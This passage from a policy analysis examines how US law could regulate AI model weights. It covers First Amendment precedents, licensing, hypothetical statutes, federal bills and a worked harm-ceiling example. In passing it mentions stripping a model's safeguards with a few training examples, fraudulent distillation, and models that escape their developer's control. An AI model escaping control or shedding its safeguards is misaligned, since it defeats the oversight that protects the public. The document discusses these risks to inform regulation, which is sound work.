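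*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a firmer precedent because the Sixth Circuit never withdrew it. Peter Junger taught a law course on computers and wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a chapter of his textbook on paper without a licence, but would need one to export it electronically. The district judge ruled against him and counted the exemption for print in the government's favour because it left people another way to communicate. The Sixth Circuit held instead that the First Amendment protects code as a means of exchanging ideas about programming. It called for intermediate scrutiny because code also performs functions, and it drew no conclusion from the print exemption.

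The Sixth Circuit said the government would have to prove that the harms were real and that the rules would reduce them "in a direct and material way". It then returned the case to the district judge because the rules had changed. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, therefore overstates the ruling when it says the court found that the government had failed this test.

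So different judges regarded the same gap as a rational line, an absurdity and a point in the government's favour. They could disagree because leaving print alone made the rules less effective but also less of a burden on speech. The rules did lose some of their effect in 1997, when volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of the encryption program PGP and rebuilt a working copy. But this took many people a lot of work, so the government could at least argue that it had controlled the more dangerous form.

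Printing would not be a practical way around a law restricting the publication of a large AI model's weights. At 5,000 numbers to a page, the roughly 120 billion weights of gpt-oss-120b would fill 24 million pages. Under such a law, the closest equivalent to the printed book would be hosted access, which lets people use a model and read its answers but not download its weights.

### Whether weights are speech

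No court decision discussed here settles whether weights are speech. Rozenshtein thinks they generally are not. A programmer can learn an idea by reading source code, but even an expert can't learn much from billions of weights without running the model or analysing it by computer. People distribute weights mainly to make machines do something. He borrows an example from Orin Kerr, another law professor. Handing somebody a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make every padlock speech. If it did, the First Amendment would cover nearly everything.

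He allows two exceptions. If someone published weights as a protest against regulation, intermediate scrutiny would apply. A restriction on weights might also violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, but he notes that most people use hosted models and never need the weights.

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Michel Paradis (2024) disputes the argument that model weights are not speech because people cannot read them. Nobody can read the marks on a CD either, yet the First Amendment protects the music. He regards a language model's weights as an encoded collection of other people's speech, chosen and arranged by the developer. The Supreme Court has protected that kind of editorial judgment in newspapers and, in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in social media feeds. For example, he says a model trained only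 on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. He therefore wants strict scrutiny for laws on the size, development or distribution of language models, but would allow looser review of laws on the algorithms that run them.

His argument applies only to models trained on language. He assumes that a model of protein folding gets no more protection than other scientific data. If courts accepted this distinction, a government could more easily restrict a specialised biology model than a chatbot with the same biological capabilities.

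The Center for Democracy & Technology takes a similar view, but more tentatively. It accepts that judges in the encryption cases cared about whether people could read the code, which may count against weights. But it considers weights "arguably more expressive" than encryption software, because users can generate a vast range of writing and images with them. Courts have also recognised a right to receive information, so the lack of a human author might not matter.

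Paradis has the stronger argument about readability, since computers store almost all modern speech in a form nobody can read. His comparison with a CD is weaker on another point, because playing a CD returns the song a musician recorded, while a model can produce a working attack on a bank that nobody involved in training it wrote or chose. A government that restricts the model because it can produce such attacks isn't objecting to anybody's choice of training data.

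Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, by three law professors, compares a law like California's SB 1047 to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is valid even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. The professors expect courts to apply intermediate scrutiny at most, and think SB 1047 would have survived it. A law would fail if officials deliberately set impossibly high safety standards, or rejected developers' safety certifications without reading them.

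Courts seem most likely to apply intermediate scrutiny to a law aimed at hacking ability. The Sixth Circuit applied it to source code, as did the Second Circuit in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. Judges could follow these cases without deciding exactly how expressive weights are. A law that defined dangerous models by the topics of their outputs would be more likely to face strict scrutiny.

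A law on hosted access raises a different question because customers receive answers rather than weights. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, published by the think tank TechFreedom, argues that the First Amendment protects those answers. He relies partly on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans send in a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. He reasons that a right to read the *Peking Review* extends to what a chatbot writes. He adds that developers make editorial choices when they select training data and decide what a model should refuse.

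The law professor Peter Salib disagrees, arguing that a model's answers are neither its developer's speech nor its user's. But he accepts that a milder First Amendment review applies when the government regulates tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech. The case later settled, so no higher court reviewed her decision.

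### Licences and Ben Vagle's proposal

A licensing law faces a constitutional problem even if it has no gaps. A rule requiring official permission to publish is a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. One reason is that a refusal stops the speech altogether, whereas the threat of a later penalty only discourages it. The Center for Democracy & Technology expects courts to treat a licence requirement for publishing weights as a prior restraint. It thinks the scheme would almost certainly fail without clear criteria, a time limit for decisions and quick access to a judge. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court also put the burden of proof on the censor.

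Vagle (October 2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections either way. This is sensible, because if a legislature left them out and a court later held that weights were speech, the whole scheme could fail, possibly just as a dangerous model was ready for release. Protections such as deadlines and appeals would be useful even if weights were not speech, because they would make it harder for officials to favour one company or punish another. Without them, a developer can face an order like the June 2026 directive on Fable and Mythos, which gave no details of the danger.

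The burden of proof is the hardest protection to reconcile with safety. A dangerous model can pass current tests, so officials who had to prove danger would sometimes have to license a model they had good reason to worry about. A firm deadline could have the same effect if testing took longer than expected. A legislature could reduce the problem by letting officials extend the deadline once for a stated reason. It could also define the danger as a score on a published test, which would be easier to prove in court than a prediction about attackers.

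Disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 are easier to defend. The Center for Democracy & Technology notes that courts usually review compelled disclosure by businesses less strictly, and that a report published along with a model doesn't delay anyone's speech. It is less sure about reports that developers must give the government before release, because officials could use them to pressure a developer not to publish.

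### Two invented statutes

Suppose Congress considers two licensing laws, both limited to models that score above a set level on a test of hacking ability. The download law requires a licence to publish such a model's weights but does not cover hosted use or fine-tuning access. The hosting law requires a licence to offer hosted use or fine-tuning access but lets anyone publish the weights. Both include the protections in Vagle's proposal, so the main issue is the gaps in what they cover.

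If the purpose of the download law is to keep hacking help from attackers, a challenger will argue that attackers can get the same help from a hosted model. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) makes a version of this argument, calling the distinction between open and closed models "somewhat arbitrary". The challenger may also suspect pretext, since the law spares companies that sell hosted models and burdens their competitors. The government can reply, as Florida did, that it began with the worst part of the problem. It can argue that downloads are the worst part because nobody can monitor or cut off people who have downloaded the weights.

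Foreign open-weight models are a more serious difficulty, because Congress can't make their developers apply for a licence. This gap is evidence that the law is ineffective, but not that its stated purpose is a pretext, because Congress couldn't avoid leaving it. The result may depend on how an American developer's model compares with those people can already download. If it were far ahead, refusing a licence would delay attackers, and the law should pass intermediate scrutiny. If it were no better than GLM-5.3, refusing a licence would prevent very little, and the developer would have a strong case even under intermediate scrutiny.

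If Congress states its purpose as preventing mistakes that nobody can correct, a law that omits hosted models is barely underinclusive, because a provider can withdraw a hosted model. The government would still have to show what harm an irreversible release could do and, under strict scrutiny, that the threshold covered few harmless models.

The hosting law is much harder to defend if its purpose is to keep hacking help from attackers. A developer who was refused a licence to host a model could instead post its weights online, and anyone could then use the model without being watched. The form that the encryption rules left unregulated at least took more work to use. The government might fairly argue that hosted models reach more people, a consideration that helped to justify the TikTok law. It might also argue that hosted models are usually more capable, but this argument fails because the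 law applies only above a threshold, and two models with the same score are equally good at hacking however people get them. A judge might well conclude that the law was ineffective or that Congress really wanted to control what popular chatbots tell people.

A different purpose could also justify the hosting law. If Congress wanted companies to screen their customers and keep records for investigators, it would make sense to cover only companies that have customers to screen. But Congress would then have to make poor screening or record-keeping the only grounds for refusing a licence.

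The table sets out how much damage the gap would probably do in each case.

| Law and stated purpose | Rational-basis review | Intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download law, to keep hacking help from attackers | None | Little if the model is ahead of existing downloads, serious if it isn't | Serious, and possibly fatal |
| Download law, to prevent irreversible releases | None | Little | Little, though the law could fail for other reasons |
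| Hosting law, to keep hacking help from attackers | Little | Serious, and possibly fatal | Almost certainly fatal |
| Hosting law, to make providers screen customers | None | Little | Moderate, since milder rules might do |

The two laws may face different levels of scrutiny. On Rozenshtein's view, the download law would usually need only a rational basis because weights aren't speech, while the hosting law might have to meet a stricter test because it could stop people from using a model at all. Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to the download law. A court that followed *Junger* would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to the download law, and the outcome would then depend on evidence about how much more capable the model was than those attackers could already download.

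Congress would also have to state the law's purpose when it passed it. Under intermediate or strict scrutiny, the government has to defend a law by the interests it actually pursued, and its lawyers can't justify a poorly fitting law with a better reason they came up with after someone sued.

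## Options for closing the gaps

Legislators can widen a rule to cover more access routes, put duties on the businesses that models pass through, or make a capability less useful to attackers however they got it. No option closes every gap, and each burdens someone who means no harm.

| Option | Gap it closes | Gap it leaves or opens | Harmless activity it burdens | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
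| One capability test for every route | Developers can't escape coverage by choosing another route | Models nobody tests, and harms the test doesn't measure | Safe models that still have to take the test | A government testing body or licensed evaluators |
| Different duties per route, set to the same remaining risk | Strict rules on one route that push users to a laxer one | Wrong estimates of the risk on each route | Publication of useful models whose risk developers can't reduce | A regulator with technical staff |
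| Coverage of modified and distilled models | Cheap changes that make a safe model dangerous | Private copies and anonymous modifiers | Adapting models for ordinary work | A regulator for companies, repositories for everyone else |
| Rules against circumvention | Fraudulent copying from hosted models | Developers abroad | Research that collects a model's answers | Providers, prosecutors and sanctions officials |
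| Duties on intermediaries | Dangerous models on popular services | Private machines, file sharing and foreign services | Ordinary customers' privacy | Regulators of repositories and cloud companies |
| Staged release | Faults that early users reveal | Everything after the final stage | Research and business that has to wait | Developers, or a licensing authority |
| Agreement between states, and conditions on market access | Publication abroad | Countries that stay out, and criminals | Start-ups that use cheap foreign models | Trade officials and partner governments |
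| Accepting the gap and strengthening later defences | Every AI route at once | Harms with no later point of control | Customers who have to pass extra checks | Regulators of the industries concerned |

### One capability test for every route

A law could cover any model that scores above a set level on a test of a dangerous skill, whether its developer hosts it, sells fine-tuning access or publishes the weights. This would close a gap left by the administration's voluntary framework, which reportedly exempts a model from review if its developer plans to publish the weights.

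The law would have to specify how many attempts testers give a model. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in only one of ten attempts in CAISI's test, but an attacker who could keep trying would probably succeed eventually. A threshold based on single attempts would understate the danger to any target that doesn't notice failed attempts. Testers should allow the model as many attempts as a realistic attacker could make.

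Each kind of harm also needs its own test, because a test for hacking ability would not flag the image generators people use to make synthetic child sexual abuse material. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) points out that people make this material with open-weight models far smaller than those most proposals cover.

Since nobody can test every model for everything, the law needs an easy way to decide which ones to test. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), uses training computation. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and let officials raise that threshold but not lower it. Unlike the European Commission, these officials couldn't add a dangerous model that fell below the threshold, such as a more capable successor to Kimi K2.5.

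### Different duties, the same remaining risk

A regulator could instead set a ceiling on the harm that remains after a developer has taken precautions, and let developers meet it by whatever means their route allows. If a model would cause *a* units of harm on a route without controls, and the ceiling is *L*, the controls have to stop at least this share of the harm:

*e* = 1 − *L*/*a*

Suppose the ceiling is 10 units of harm a year. If a hosted model would otherwise cause 50 units, its provider needs filters and monitoring that stop 80% of the harm. A fine-tuning service that would otherwise cause 30 units has to stop about 67%, by screening jobs and checking customers. For published weights, *e* is close to zero, so the developer has to reduce *a* before release, for example by filtering the training data. The developer could publish a model that would cause 8 units of harm but not one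 that would cause 40.

For dangerous models, open weights will often be the only access route that fails this standard, and their supporters may object that the standard is equal in name only. But if *a* counts only the harm a release adds, a developer could still publish a model no better than the models already available to download. The regulator would then have to watch for small additions that together become large.

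The ceiling on harm should apply to the model as a whole, because a model offered on three routes could cause 30 units of harm while meeting a separate limit of 10 on each. The regulator also has to set the duties for all routes together, since strict screening of fine-tuning customers may lead some of them to download the weights instead and raise *a* for that route.

Nobody can estimate *a* precisely, so the regulator would have to rely on things it can measure, such as how many test attacks get past a provider's filters or how many malicious fine-tuning jobs the provider catches.

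A statute that sets separate duties for each access route has to define those routes. Dean W. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, drafted a definition of "distribution mode" that includes open-weights release, open-source release, hosted use and distribution on a device, such as a model built into a phone. The definition doesn't mention fine-tuning access, so if a legislature copied it, judges would have to decide whether a fine-tuning service counts as hosted use.

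### Modified and distilled models

Ball's draft also treats anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise substantially modifies a model as the developer of the result. This would cover a person who strips a model's safeguards with ten training examples, whom the EU's one-third threshold misses, but it would also cover many harmless people. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and its users were increasingly publishing adapted versions of existing models.

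A narrower rule could apply only to people who take a model above the capability threshold and publish or sell a version with weaker safeguards or stronger dangerous skills. It would cover someone who posts an "uncensored" copy of a model that is good at hacking, but would add no duties for a business that fine-tunes a model on its own invoices. The rule would not cover people who modify a model privately, and anonymous uploaders could ignore it unless repositories enforced it.

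With fine-tuning access, the customer chooses the examples and the provider runs the training, so the law also has to specify which of them counts as having modified the model. The provider is the more practical choice because it can inspect the examples and officials know where to find it.

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model. An order would also apply to versions that people make by fine-tuning the model, storing its weights at lower precision, removing parts of it or merging it with another. Otherwise, a developer could evade an order by releasing a slightly altered copy. An order would also cover any model developed after it took effect and trained "in substantial part" on the restricted model's outputs.

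This last provision has limited reach because an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. A foreign company that distills the model for its own purposes isn't acting together with the developer, so the order would probably not bind it. The order also would not cover a student model finished before it was issued.

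Congress could deal with such companies directly by making it an offence to collect a hosted model's answers by fraud to train another model. Since opening fraudulent accounts already breaks the providers' terms, the main effect would be heavier penalties, which might deter companies with business in the United States. The offence should depend on deception, such as using false identities or returning after a ban. Providers commonly forbid customers to use a model's answers to build a competitor. If breaking that term were enough, the government would be protecting providers from honest rivals, and researchers who collect thousands of answers to study a model's faults would also risk prosecution.

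Violations would often be hard to prove, as the dispute over Kimi K3 showed. The best evidence would usually be the provider's records of accounts and payments, so even a criminal law would depend on providers monitoring their customers.

### Repositories, clouds and chips

Millions of people use open-weight models, but most get them through a few well-known businesses. A law could require repositories to remove any model a regulator has found too dangerous, cloud companies to check who rents large numbers of chips, and fine-tuning providers to screen the training jobs customers submit.

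The simplest way for a repository to enforce a ban is to compare each file's fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of banned files. This costs almost nothing, but any change to the weights changes the fingerprint, so a fine-tuned copy would pass. Testing every model's abilities would be expensive. One long attempt at UK AISI's simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, and at that price a single attempt by each of two million models would cost $92 million. Most of them are too small to be worth testing, so a repository could concentrate on large models and those that resemble a banned one.

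Cloud companies can refuse a customer but may not know which model the customer is running, and finding out could mean looking at data such as a hospital's patient records. Checking customers' identities is less intrusive and at least gives investigators somewhere to start.

These checks reach a larger share of the people using large models than of those using small ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on ordinary computers. At half a byte per weight, gpt-oss-120b takes up about 60 gigabytes, which an expensive desktop computer can hold. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights and takes up about 500 gigabytes, so most users have to rent a machine or pay a host. Duties on clouds and hosts therefore work best for the largest models, which are usually the most capable, though smaller models keep improving.

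Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models after developers have lost control of them, but only at the right chokepoints, meaning places that many people have to pass through and only a few businesses control. Advanced chips and large-scale chip rental qualify, as do unpublished weights, which only their developer has. Hosted models partly qualify, because a company that wants to distill a leading model needs access to one. Published weights don't qualify, because anyone with a copy can supply everyone else. If these are the right chokepoints, export controls can do much more about the next open-weight model than about those already released.

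In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes proposes building controls into chips. A chip with an attestation feature can produce a verifiable record of what it has run, and governments could limit the computing power available for work without such a record. In principle this would cover every route that needs those chips, including the use of stolen weights. But removing safeguards takes so little computing power that it might fall below any workable limit. Gomes acknowledges that chips already in use lack the feature and that the system raises civil-liberties problems. A government that could check what every advanced chip was doing would have far more power than it needs to stop a few attackers.

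### Staged release

A developer that releases a model in stages can stop if it finds a problem. One comment to NTIA recommended that developers start with controlled access, wait long enough to see whether substantial harms emerge, and publish the weights only once they are confident the risks are under control. Developers can do this voluntarily, or a regulator can make each stage a condition of a licence.

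The delay gives defenders time to fix software flaws, but it does much less to protect people against a new virus. In both cases the benefit eventually stops growing, while researchers and small businesses keep waiting.

A hosted stage with few incidents is also weak evidence that releasing the weights will be safe. While the model is hosted, the provider's filters block many harmful requests, and customers know the provider may be monitoring them. Neither is true after the weights are released. However long the hosted stage lasts, the developer has to test the model without the filters to learn what attackers could do with the weights.

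### Weights that are already public

All the options so far work better before the weights are published than after. Once weights are public, a government can forbid people to distribute or use them, but opponents argue that such a ban would stop only people who obey the law. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that a US ban would stop American companies and researchers from using the weights, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them".

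MacCarthy compares this argument to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material even though some people break those laws. He also denies that a banned model would be easy to get. An attacker would have to download it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law. A ban would drive dangerous models into the same underground markets as stolen credit cards and make them unattractive to ordinary users.

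A ban would make a model harder to find, which would put off people who act on impulse or have few skills. Others could still get it without a repository. When Meta's LLaMA 1 leaked in 2023, people passed it around through file sharing, and they can run many models on their own machines.

His comparison with abuse images is closer than the one with guns, because images and models are both files that people can copy for free. But removing one copy of an abuse image achieves more than removing one copy of a model, because each viewing of the image harms the victim again. If a model helps people attack a power grid, one capable group may need only a single copy to do it. A ban could therefore deter nearly everyone and still fail to prevent most of the harm, if the few people it doesn't deter are the most dangerous.

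A ban makes most sense for models with little legitimate use, such as image generators modified to produce abuse material, and least sense for strong general models such as GLM-5.3, which are valuable to researchers, businesses and defenders. Hugging Face, for example, needed an open-weight model to deal with the attack on its systems. An exemption for verified defenders would reduce the loss from banning such a model.

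### Weights published abroad

To reach developers and customers outside American jurisdiction, MacCarthy mainly proposes that the United States cooperate with China on a few narrow, technical dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. The two countries already work together against child pornography networks and online scam centres, and he thinks they could also cooperate on these dangers while still disagreeing about chip exports.

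He would also make compliance with American safety rules a condition of access to the US market for all models, open and closed, foreign and domestic. This would give the United States something to bargain with. He argues that leaving open-weight models out of US reviews gives up an incentive for China to cooperate.

A condition on market access puts more pressure on a company that sells its models than on one that gives them away. Moonshot would still lose something, since American companies such as Anysphere build products on its models and others pay for hosted access. Officials would have to enforce the condition against those American companies, which would need to know and disclose which models their products contain. Criminals would ignore the condition, but it might persuade a foreign developer to have a model tested before publication, when testing can still make a difference. If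 the developer decides it can manage without American customers, it will publish anyway and American start-ups will lose a cheap supplier.

An agreement between a few governments could cover most of the training of advanced models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites estimates that the United States has roughly three quarters of the world's cluster performance in GPUs, the chips most used for AI, and China has about 15%. Running a finished model is much less concentrated, since public cloud companies offer GPUs in 30 countries and an attacker needs access to them in only one. Agreements are therefore better suited to controlling what developers train and publish than who uses it.

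Gomes proposes an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Inspectors can notice missing uranium, but they can't detect copied weights the same way, because the original file stays in place. Chips would be easier to count than copies of weights, which is another reason Gomes is interested in hardware controls.

NTIA warned that the risks of open-weight models will persist whatever the United States does if other countries able to build them don't restrict them too. It also warned that U.S. restrictions could drive investment and researchers abroad.

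### Accepting the gap and strengthening other defences

If a government can't control how people get a capability, it may still be able to stop them from using it. Someone with instructions for making a virus may need to order DNA, and the companies that make DNA can refuse to supply it. Under a screening rule, the company compares each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and checks who the customer is. The check works the same way whether the customer learned what to order from a hosted model, a download or a textbook, so switching between AI routes doesn't help them avoid it.

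In the first invented example of displacement, a rule on one route reduced harm from 100 units to 49.6. A later defence that stopped 40% of the harm from every route would reduce it to 60 on its own, and to about 30 with the rule. Such a defence is worth having even if it isn't very effective, because it also covers the routes the rule leaves out.

But a screening rule can also be underinclusive. If it covers only some companies, an attacker can order from another, perhaps in a different country. An attacker might also split an order between several suppliers or buy a machine that makes DNA. A capable model might help design a sequence that doesn't resemble anything on the list.

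Hacking has no single point like this that most attacks have to pass through. The nearest equivalent is fixing software flaws quickly, but many organisations are slow to install updates. Accepting the gap is therefore riskier for hacking, even though defenders can use the same models as attackers.

A government could accept a gap and monitor the risk. NTIA described an approach in which the government leaves weights unrestricted but continually evaluates both open and closed models, so that it can respond if one presents an unacceptable risk. This would preserve the benefits of openness and give officials time to build expertise. It would also be expensive, and if evaluators found a serious danger after the weights were released, only stronger defences would help.

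### The federal proposals

Three federal proposals would let the government stop the release or use of a dangerous model. Only the FRONTIER Act's text is public, so the table's columns for the other two are based on news reports and a law firm's summary.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft bill | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Very large models from the biggest developers | Models with the most advanced capabilities |
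| Routes covered | Hosted use, fine-tuning access, published weights and internal use | Release and use; no public details on separate routes | Release; no public details on separate routes |
| Who could stop a model | The commerce secretary, subject to review in court | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, subject to challenge in federal court |
| Modified and distilled models | Emergency orders apply to many of them | No public details | No public details |
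| Position in early December 2026 | Introduced in July; Trahan is reworking it | Private draft | No published text; talks had stalled by late September |

The FRONTIER Act defines deployment as California's SB 53 does, so it covers all three ways of offering a model to outsiders. It also requires a developer to publish a new report when it adds fine-tuning access to a hosted model or publishes the model's weights, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer therefore couldn't rely on an assessment of the hosted version when it later released the weights. But the report may come out at the same time as the model, so officials might learn of a dangerous release too late to stop it.

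An emergency order could restrict only some "means or channels of access", such as downloads, and leave hosted use alone. The commerce secretary would have to find an imminent risk that the model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Time limits protect developers from arbitrary officials, but they suit hosted models better than open weights. If an order lapses too early, officials can restrict a hosted model again with a new order, but they can't recall copies of weights that the developer published in the meantime.

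The bill addresses the problem of each route serving as the other's baseline, but somewhat unclearly. It doesn't count information that people can find in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer could point to a textbook but not to a rival's model. But elsewhere the bill counts help with weapons only if it is "not publicly available", and a developer might argue that a model anyone can download makes the help public. Congress should settle this in the text, because the answer could decide whether the law applies to most new open-weight models.

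Anthropic's draft would use similar thresholds for deaths and damage, but only for harm from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Asking a judge first would give developers more protection, but a developer could publish a model's weights within minutes, before a hearing could take place.

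According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the draft would cover a developer of very large models only if it earns more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test matters for open weights because a company that gives its models away can have little revenue and still spend heavily. The FRONTIER Act requires an annual audit only if a developer meets both a revenue test and a spending test, though its revenue threshold is just $50 million over three years.

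Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the Senate draft from John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. In Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), an aide and a lobbyist said the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. The effect on developers that publish weights would depend largely on whether those steps include anticipating what others do with their models, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

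The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. By 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues, Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without him. The original bill would stop states from placing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, but her version would override only state laws that are less strict.

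Bills still pending in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Cruz has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). President Trump would still have to sign any bill, or Congress would have to override his veto, and he has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

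### One model on three routes

Suppose an American company trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ calculations and finds that it is very good at hacking. The company wants to host it from January, add fine-tuning access in May and publish the weights in November. A hypothetical law combines a capability test, duties matched to each access route and duties on intermediaries. It requires the test for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and it caps the harm from each model that fails at 12 units a year across all routes.

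The model scores above the hacking threshold before its January launch, so the law covers it on every access route. Hosted use would cause 40 units of harm a year without controls. The company's filters and monitoring stop 80% of that harm, which leaves 8 units a year. Businesses that resell access have to check their customers' identities.

In May the company has only 4 units of harm left under the ceiling. Fine-tuning access would cause 20 units without controls, so the company must prevent 80% of that harm too. It screens training examples, limits each verified customer to a few jobs and keeps its filters running on the customised versions.

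In November the company tests a copy with the refusals removed and estimates that publication would add 30 units, for a total of 42. The regulator forbids publication. The company then gives operators of important systems special access so that they can find and fix flaws in those systems, which halves the harm on every route every four months.

| Date | Hosted use | Fine-tuning access | Open weights | Total | Result |
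|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 8 | – | – | 8 | Allowed |
| May | 8 | 4 | – | 12 | Allowed |
| November | 8 | 4 | 30 | 42 | Publication refused |
| The following July | 2 | 1 | 7.5 | 10.5 | Publication allowed |

After the model is published in July, repositories have to look for modified copies that are better at hacking, and companies that host it have to monitor their customers as the developer does. Cloud companies check the identity of anyone who rents enough chips to run the model.

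The FRONTIER Act wouldn't cover this model, because it took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. If the company had used more, it would have had to publish a report in January and probably again in May and November. It could still have released the weights in November unless the commerce secretary had issued an emergency order.

The invented law also has gaps. From January, a thief could steal the weights, since none of the law's three parts requires the company to secure its servers. A foreign developer could distill the hosted model and publish the student model in March without taking the test. The regulator would then have to reconsider its refusal in November, because people could already download something similar and the company's own release might add much less than 30 units. Some malicious fine-tuning customers would get past the screening, and a person who needed only one answer could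 get it before anyone closed the account.

After July, nobody could monitor people who run the model on their own machines. If a well-meaning company then retrained the model and made it much better at hacking, the estimate of 7.5 units would be too low. A repository might remove the retrained version, but the regulator couldn't withdraw its approval of the original.
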